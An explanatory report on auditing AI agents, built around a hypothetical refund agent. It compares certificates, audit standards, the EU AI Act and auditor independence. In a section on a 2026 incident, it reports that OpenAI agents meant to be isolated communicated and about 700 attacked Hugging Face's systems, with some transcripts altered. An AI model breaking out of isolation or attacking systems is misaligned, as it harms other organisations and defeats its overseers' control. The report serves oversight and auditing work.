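| Outcomes | Sampled conversations, leaks and payments in September | October may be different |

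An audit of the retailer's management could miss fault D, because the retailer may have a careful procedure for reviewing changes. An audit of the design would find the fault if the auditor asked whether each payment instruction carries a unique reference, which would allow the provider to recognise and ignore a repeat. An audit of outcomes would find the 100 extra payments even if nobody asked that question, but only after customers had received the money.

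Kim and colleagues examine process and outcomes together because each alone gives an incomplete picture of a system's quality. They assume that good processes lead to better systems. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that confirming it would take long studies across many fields.

An auditor who checks a control on only one date can miss times when it was off. Suppose someone switched off the approval step from 4 to 6 September to clear a backlog. An auditor who inspected the settings on 30 September would find the control in place. An earlier version of the PCAOB sampling standard advised auditors to use a method that could select items from the entire period. If large refunds are spread evenly over the month, a random sample of 60 has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.9⁶⁰) of including at least one from those three days.

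### Limited and reasonable assurance

Even a thorough audit can reach the wrong conclusion. According to ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, an engagement under ISAE 3000 can provide one of two levels of confidence, called reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states an opinion directly, such as "the failure rate was below 1%". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and typically reports having found nothing to suggest that the claim was wrong.

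The evidence behind the two wordings can be very different, though they look similar to a casual reader. Suppose an auditor giving limited assurance interviews the retailer's engineers, reads their test reports and looks at 60 conversations. Faults A and B together affect 1.5% of conversations, so there is a 40% chance (0.985⁶⁰) that the 60 contain neither. In that case, the auditor could truthfully report that nothing had come to its attention, although the agent was mishandling about 1,600 conversations a month.

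### Four levels for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for company-wide audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on trusting the company. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit can still miss | Cost |
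|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system; some internal documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of systems' internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
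| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; checks on hardware; inspections at short notice by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At AAL-2, the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. For example, it reruns a sample of the company's evaluations and checks that the model it tested is the one customers use.

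In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They considered the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

Much of the scale doesn't apply to the retailer, which has no secret training runs. Auditing one refund agent should also cost far less than auditing a company that builds frontier models. But more access still lets an auditor reach conclusions with more confidence, as the next table shows. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

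| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| The chat window and the published terms | Probe the agent as a customer | Fault B, and fault A if the published terms are current |
| Traces with the text of messages | Draw a random sample and search every reply | The rates of faults A and B; all cases of fault C |
| The payment provider's statement | Reconcile payments with refunds | All cases of fault D |
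| Settings, staff and earlier test results | Test controls and trace causes | Why each fault occurred and whether it could recur |

The retailer rents its language model, so an auditor who wanted to examine the model's internals would need the supplier's permission.

Customers have the least access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build interfaces that let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. A customer could use such an interface to check her own refund, but if it relied on the retailer's traces, a customer who had been refunded twice would see only one payment.

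*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of an AI companion called Lita, compared Lita's statements about itself with users' judgements, the logs of what it stored and its source code. Users' judgements show which statements they believe, and the logs and code show which mechanisms ran. An auditor needs both to show that users believed a statement when the mechanism behind it hadn't run. Users couldn't carry out this audit themselves because it requires the logs and code.

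### An early test of an assurance framework

There is little evidence on how well such procedures work in practice. Zhao's method is untested, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's detection rates come from a mathematical model. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have at least tried their framework on real systems.

In one audit method, the assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then rates both the process and the outcomes at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade means the assessor didn't have enough access to judge.

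Two members of the research team applied the framework to two systems. One was a tool that labelled business documents at a large private company, which had already decommissioned it. They interviewed four employees there. The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there, including three end users. The researchers also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinions of the framework.

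The interviews revealed that the company had built the document tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, with scant evidence that it was feasible. One of the designers said the developers hadn't properly consulted the intended users, so they were "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end user wanted to know how the system affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, and some of the earlier teams' knowledge had been lost. Kim and colleagues conclude that an early assessment may be the most valuable, because problems are easier to fix then and the people who made the decisions are still there.

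Most of the experts considered the framework comprehensive and usable, but some warned that assessors might reach different judgements and that mistakes could have serious consequences when a system is risky. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

This evidence comes from 17 people and two systems, neither of which was a deployed agent. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and gave them a ten-minute presentation to judge from. They also revised the framework while using it on the first system. Most importantly for the refund agent, they collected no data on outcomes in either trial: no performance figures, datasets or documentation. They therefore tested the interviews about process, but not the part of the framework needed to find a false promise or a double payment. Nobody knew in advance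 how many problems each system had, so the trials can't show how many the framework missed.

Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and call for long-term studies comparing teams that use the framework with teams that don't. Their funders included NIST and the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services.

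## What current certificates and laws require

A shop that wants to buy the refund agent is more likely to ask the retailer for certificates than to commission its own audit. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report, ISO 42001 certification and AIUC-1 certification for its product. A vendor may also show a validation report from a firm it hired.

| What the buyer sees | Who examines | What they examine | Period | What it establishes about the agent's behaviour |
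|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | An accounting firm | The design of the controls around a system | One date | Nothing directly |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An accounting firm | The design and operation of those controls | Often three to twelve months | Nothing directly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | How the organisation manages AI | Three years, with yearly checks | Nothing directly |
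| AIUC-1 certificate | The company behind the standard and an accredited auditor | One agent and its safeguards | A yearly audit, with tests at least quarterly | Whether it passed adversarial tests |
| Model validation | A firm that the vendor hires | Whatever the two agree on | Whatever the two agree on | Depends on the tests and criteria |

### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Only licensed accounting firms can issue the report (Wisnieski, 2026, *SOC 2 Isn't A Software Feature, It's An Independent Attestation*), though some software vendors claim that their own platforms can perform the audit.

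The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). A report needn't cover all five. The report from Prog Leasing (2025), a lease-to-own company, covers all five over the twelve months to June 2025, while the one from QuesTek Innovations (2025) covers only security over three months. Both are Type 2 reports, so a buyer who saw only that label might think they were equivalent.

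METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) shows how much the audited organization decides. It concerns the platform on which METR, a research nonprofit, evaluates AI models. METR wrote the description of the platform, selected the criteria, identified the risks and listed the controls. The accounting firm then judged whether the description was fair and the controls were suitably designed. METR had chosen only the security category, so the opinion covers matters such as access rights and encryption, but not whether METR's evaluations of models are accurate.

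This is a Type 1 report, so the opinion applies to a single day, 1 August 2025. The firm signed it four and a half months later. The firm concluded that the controls would meet the criteria "if its controls operated effectively", but it didn't test whether they did. For a Type 2 report, the auditor tests this over the whole period the report covers. The accounting firm KPMG says this examination also identifies where the controls deviated from their intended design.

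METR's report excludes the controls at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, and assumes that they work. A report on the refund agent could likewise exclude the supplier of its language model and the payment provider. The buyer would then need separate evidence about both.

A security report would probably miss fault C, in which the agent reveals another customer's address. The agent needs access to the order database to do its job, so a control that keeps unauthorised users out wouldn't stop it. Processing integrity is more relevant to fault D, the double refund. Suppose the retailer's controls require accounts staff to compare refunds with the payment provider's statement every week. An auditor who tested that control over a year would learn whether staff had done the comparison, and the comparison would show about 100 extra payments a month. If the retailer had no such control,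 the auditor might report a gap in the design without learning that anyone had received a refund twice.

A SOC 2 report therefore shows whether an outsider can rely on the company, but only for the controls in its scope, and it is not intended for every outsider. METR's report is for its management, the platform's users, business partners and regulators with enough knowledge to understand it. Under the same terms, the shop considering buying the refund agent could use the retailer's report, but a customer whose refund the agent had refused could not.

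### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for developing or using AI. An organisation can get a certificate by passing an audit. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, a certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full audit before renewal.

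ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets extra rules for certifiers that audit AI management. The rules cover certifiers' competence, their impartiality and the time they must spend on an audit. Under the final draft's impartiality rules, a certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may point out something that could be improved, but it may not recommend a specific solution. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment".

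These rules reduce the self-review threat, which arises when certifiers judge systems they helped design, but they don't cover everything that makes an audit independent. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander note that ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't address whether the auditor uses the same AI model as the client, or whether somebody could have altered the evidence.

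The bigger limitation for a buyer is that the audit examines how the organisation manages its AI work. The final draft bases audit time on the number of people involved in that work, adjusted for other factors. This makes sense for an audit of management, but the refund agent could go from 1,000 conversations a month to 100,000 without the retailer hiring anyone. A certifier might check that somebody at the retailer is responsible for keeping the agent's source documents current, but it wouldn't need to read enough conversations to find out how often the agent promises customers 90 days.

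ISO/IEC 42006 separates product certification from management system certification. An AI product can have its own certification scheme and mark of conformity, and the management system certificate can be part of the evidence for it. A retailer that advertised its refund agent as "ISO 42001 certified" would be claiming more than the certificate supports, because the certificate covers the organisation's management system.

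### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the buyer wants to know, because it applies to a particular agent and requires testing of that agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, which cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists logging among these controls. Under it, companies should keep records of the system's actions and outputs, where permitted, to support investigations and audits.

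Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process. Schellman is an assessment firm and the first that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard. Once the company has chosen which agent to certify, four steps follow, which usually take four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC examines the agent's policies, documents and safeguards to find gaps.
2. AIUC works with the company to close the gaps, which can include changes to policies and technical work.
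3. AIUC tests the agent with adversarial scenarios. They cover risks such as made-up statements, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the agent reads.
4. The auditor evaluates the evidence against the standard.

AIUC then issues the certificate. An earlier announcement from Schellman (2026) describes the same division of work, in which AIUC runs the technical tests and issues certificates while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes reports. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs as well as documents.

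The tests involve thousands of scenarios, and AIUC repeats them at least every three months. The standard's control on tool calls, as copied in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, requires outside experts to test at least this often. Quarterly testing is frequent for a certification, but the refund agent has 300,000 conversations in three months. If a change to its instructions introduced fault A the day after a test, the agent could make 3,000 false promises before the next test.

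#### What the tests would find

The scenarios are well suited to finding fault C, since a tester would try to get other people's data out of the agent. They could also reveal fault A if the testers had the current returns policy and not the outdated page. They are less likely to reveal fault B, the refusal of a valid request. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists the common risks in customer service as data leakage, hallucinations, prompt injection, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and weak procedures for passing customers to a person. That list does not include refusing valid requests, and an attacker has no reason to ask for a refund that is already due. A test of tool calls would miss fault D unless it also recorded what the payment provider received, because the agent calls the payment tool only once.

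Passing the tests shows that the agent behaved correctly, by AIUC's criteria, in the situations tested. Repeating them after a change gives some evidence that it still does. Because the scenarios are deliberately hostile, the results don't show how often the agent fails with ordinary customers. The refund agent could pass every test and still wrongly refuse 500 people a month. Adversarial tests therefore can't support a statement as broad as the one AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani made in Fieldguide's announcement, that "auditors can now confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy".

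#### Who has a stake in the certificate

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, examines the incentives in AIUC-1 certification in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

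Another problem is that AIUC helps clients close gaps and then tests the safeguards it helped put in place. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 would forbid a certifier from giving a client that kind of advice. The rule applies only to certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001, so AIUC isn't breaking it, but AIUC-1 requires much less separation between advising and testing. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant.

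AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This distinguishes AIUC from a credit rating agency. The strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear itself and which losses the policy covers. For example, a wrongly refused refund costs the customer money but might never lead to an insurance claim.

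Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what the certificate covers. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit included, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. For the refund agent, asking about tools would show whether the audit covered the payment connector.

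### Kaufman Rossin's validation of Bretton's agents

Before relying on a risk model, banks have long had it reviewed by people who didn't build it. Bretton AI, which sells agents that check bank customers' identities and investigate possible money laundering, has had its agents reviewed in a similar way. According to The Paypers, the accounting and advisory firm Kaufman Rossin examined the agents' accuracy and stability, whether people can trace their decisions, and how Bretton manages changes and monitors the agents in use.

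This scope is broader in some respects than that of AIUC-1's adversarial tests because it includes the agents' ordinary outputs, and so is relevant to whether they were right. But the published account gives no error rate, number of cases or dates, so a bank would need the full report to know what "accurate" meant. A person must review these agents' work before any final decision, according to Jason Chorlins of Kaufman Rossin, whereas the refund agent pays customers without waiting for approval.

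Bretton AI (2026) announced in June 2026 that Kaufman Rossin's financial crime and risk advisory practice was also delivering Bretton's product to the firm's own clients. This gives Kaufman Rossin a commercial interest in the product's reputation. That interest creates the self-interest and advocacy threats that the accountants' ethics code describes, though it doesn't show that the validation was lenient. A bank should ask whether the people who did the validation were separate from those who work with Bretton, and whether their pay depended on the partnership.

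### The EU AI Act

The shop can refuse to buy an agent that has no certificate. Its customers can't set that condition, so they depend more on what the law requires.

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Handling refunds isn't on the list, so the rules on logging, monitoring and conformity wouldn't apply to the refund agent as it stands. If the retailer also let the agent decide which customers could pay for a coat in instalments, that would probably count as assessing creditworthiness, and the rules would then apply to the retailer as both provider (roughly, the builder) and deployer.

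Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an agent told a customer she had 90 days to return a coat and she brought it back on day 60, the logs would help her, provided they included the text of messages.

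For most systems, Article 12 describes what the logs must make possible, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A company could therefore believe it had complied without recording its connector's retries. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that the article doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Under Article 72, the provider must have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as people use it. Of all these duties, this one comes closest to requiring the provider to measure how often the agent fails in real use. But the provider writes the plan, and one that relied on complaints would miss most cases of fault B, since many customers give up after a refusal.

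#### When a provider can assess itself

Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider has to show that it conforms to the Act. Article 43 sets out how:

| Kind of system | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, if it has not | A notified body |
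| The other listed uses, including hiring and credit | The provider |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | Whoever assesses the product under those rules |

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess conformity. The agent that decides on instalments would fall in the third row, so the retailer would assess its own agent, keep its own logs and run its own monitoring. Nobody outside the company has to examine the documents and logs before the agent goes live, although an authority can demand them afterwards.

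Ghanem and Al-Bander give self-assessment a 1 on their scale for who controls the auditor, and assessment by a notified body a 3. The 3 seems generous, because Article 43 lets most providers choose their notified body, which charges them for the work, and an outside auditor paid by the audited company gets only a 2 on the same scale.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in June 2026, postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until those dates, a buyer who wants evidence about such a system has to rely on voluntary certificates or its own contract.

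### A British toolkit for the public sector

The British government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026, is less formal. Public bodies use it to assess their own systems, and they can lower a system's recorded risk by adopting measures such as logging or having outside experts test the system. Under the toolkit, testers should be independent of the project team. Ghanem and Al-Bander object that a team could record the testing as done even if the testers used the same family of model as the system, and could count logs that the operator can rewrite. They suggest recording their three grades beside each measure, which would take little effort.

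### The United States

American measures put more emphasis on outside auditors but apply to different companies. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

The White House accord has a similar focus. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

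Two California bills from 2025 concern AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies that could certify AI systems, and would give developers of certified systems a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register could help the retailer find an auditor for the refund agent, but neither bill, as introduced, would require the retailer to hire one.

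If the retailer rents its language model from a frontier developer, it could learn something about the model's safeguards from an audit of that developer, but little about the refund agent. The returns policy, order lookup and payment connector belong to the retailer, so the developer's auditor would have no reason to examine them. Fault B may come partly from the model, but an auditor examining a developer's safety measures is unlikely to test the model with refund requests in imperfect English.

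### Records, tests and outsiders

The European rules mainly require records and monitoring, and they let providers do their own assessments for most of the listed uses. Illinois and the White House accord call for outside assessment, but only at the largest developers. AIUC-1, which is voluntary, requires regular outside tests of a particular company's agent. None of these instruments requires an independent party to randomly sample an ordinary agent's conversations and report how many went wrong.

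The refund agent is still subject to the laws that apply to any retailer. The tribunal in Moffatt's case held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer without relying on a special law on AI. In the EU, revealing a customer's address is a personal data breach, which the company may have to report to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Nobody at the retailer knows about fault C, so that period has not begun.

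## How independent audits fail, and proposed remedies

Even if a law required an outside firm to audit the refund agent every year, the retailer would still choose and pay the firm, help set the scope, and hold most of the records. Any of these could make the audit unreliable. Few researchers have studied audits of AI agents, so much of the evidence comes from older kinds of audit.

### Auditors whom the audited company pays

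In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution had to hire an outside firm to measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, and the report went to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether a different arrangement would produce more accurate reports. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system for two years, while the other group's audits changed in four ways:

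1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factories no longer paid them.
3. Engineers with no link to the auditors measured emissions again at a random sample of factories, a step known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would comply with it.

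Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms. The factories cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. More accurate audits might have had less effect if nobody had been willing to act on them.

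The experiment is strong evidence for the four changes together, but it can't show how much each contributed. A company that moved its auditor's fee into a central pool and changed nothing else might see little benefit.

Back-checks are also harder to do on conversations than on chimneys. A second firm could regrade a sample of the refund agent's conversations, but the two people who graded the same conversations in Im's study agreed only 74% of the time, so an honest auditor would look inaccurate fairly often. Back-checks would work better on the double payments and leaked addresses, where a second firm can compare records and get a definite answer.

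Companies that choose among competing auditors can pick a lenient one, as banks could with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to grade them. Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst refused to give a security the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 later lost that grade. The commission also blamed poor models of the housing market, so the 83% includes honest mistakes as well as leniency.

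Even if every auditor is honest, a company can still publish only the result it prefers. If five auditors each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a faulty agent, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of them will. If someone other than the company assigns a single auditor at random, the chance stays at 20%.

### Weak criteria and missing audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify the applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio:

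impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool selects people who would do the job well.

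A similar audit of the refund agent could compare refund rates for men and women and find no difference. It would miss fault B, the refusal of valid refunds to second-language customers, because language isn't one of the categories.

Few employers publish the bias audits of hiring tools required by New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. These figures don't establish that the others broke the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the paper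 calls "null compliance".

The city didn't resolve the ambiguity. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had received two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Complaints were a poor way to find violations because applicants may not know that a tool screened them out. When the auditors called the city's information line to report a problem with such a tool, three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place.

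A law could require every employer to declare whether it uses a screening tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, to explain why. Failing to file a declaration would then be a violation that an inspector could see. The declarations would show how many tools nobody had audited, though they wouldn't make the impact ratio a better test.

When no law sets the criterion, the auditor usually works it out with the client. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she helps clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". Fathom points out that such criteria can suit each client's circumstances, but that results from different firms then cannot be compared. The client can also influence the standard, so an outside audit can end up using the builder's own favourable definition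 of failure.

### Six days at OpenAI

Expert auditors who take no payment can still see too little. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents weren't a customer product, but the outsiders who examined them met problems that could affect an audit of any agent. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

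OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, whether the nature of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded related incidents during training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

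The investigators first planned a two-day visit. For that visit and a second one, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection favours agents already known to have taken part. After the investigators noted the gap in their draft, OpenAI invited them back a third time and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had.

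The investigators then checked whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from a separate record of messages between agents, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor makes the same kind of check by comparing a retailer's traces with the payment provider's statement. But both of the investigators' records came from OpenAI, whose systems they couldn't search themselves.

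With this evidence, the investigators could establish that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and they could reconstruct the main events in order. They couldn't determine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. Some transcripts contained altered passages, and the investigators couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. They saw no sign that the transcripts had been redacted, but had to rely on OpenAI's statement that they hadn't been.

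The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. The model doing the analysis also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, which may have made those agents' conduct look better than it was.

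The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents under investigation. They acknowledged that it might have deliberately misled them, although they found no case of this. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale gives auditors the lowest grades for technical independence if they use the same model as the system they audit. A model from another developer would have avoided this weakness, but OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to read its transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say that an investigation of this kind would have been infeasible in the time available without any AI.

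OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited the public version to 30 verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version contained more than 100. The investigators were allowed to state whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Nobody outside can check that statement, so relying on it requires trusting the investigators.

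The lack of payment didn't remove all pressure. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. An auditor who depends on a company's permission risks losing access, much as a paid auditor risks losing a client.

The investigation is also evidence that voluntary access can work. OpenAI invited the researchers back when they reported gaps, let them question nine of its own researchers in some depth, and allowed them to publish findings that embarrassed it. A regulator with legal powers could have demanded the missing material, but none existed.

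### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that, unlike earlier evaluators, embedded ones have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. This could address the main limits of the six-day investigation, which began after the damage was done and covered only a few agreed questions.

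OpenAI announced its first four agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first three organisations test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. The next table draws on the organisations' announcements, partly as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the newsletter thezvi.

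| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR had proposed |
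| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no payment; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

All four will see material that outsiders usually can't. Transluce, for example, will examine the tests on which OpenAI bases its own claims, so it may find dangers those tests don't cover. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this isn't "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

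Critics object mainly to the limits on talking to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argues that evaluators learn from employees what they are missing. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, accused the company of quietly withdrawing Altman's promise of "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

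Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, also restrict what it can publish from conversations with employees. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule does little harm when another record exists. If the retailer's engineer mentioned that the payment connector resends instructions, an auditor could confirm it from the payment provider's statement. But if the engineer described a conversation in which a director had ignored a warning, there might be no record of it.

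A narrow scope can limit an audit as much as restricted access can. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Thezvi objects more generally that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic considers this kind of check one of the purposes of embedded evaluation.

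Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity for such evaluations. But the two companies also announced a joint business group in December 2025, along with a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude, Anthropic's model. A critical report could therefore hurt the reputation of a product that Accenture earns money from.

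On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the condition that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they examine. Accenture's other work with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that condition. Outsiders would have to take Accenture's objectivity on trust, although the other work doesn't show that it will be lenient.

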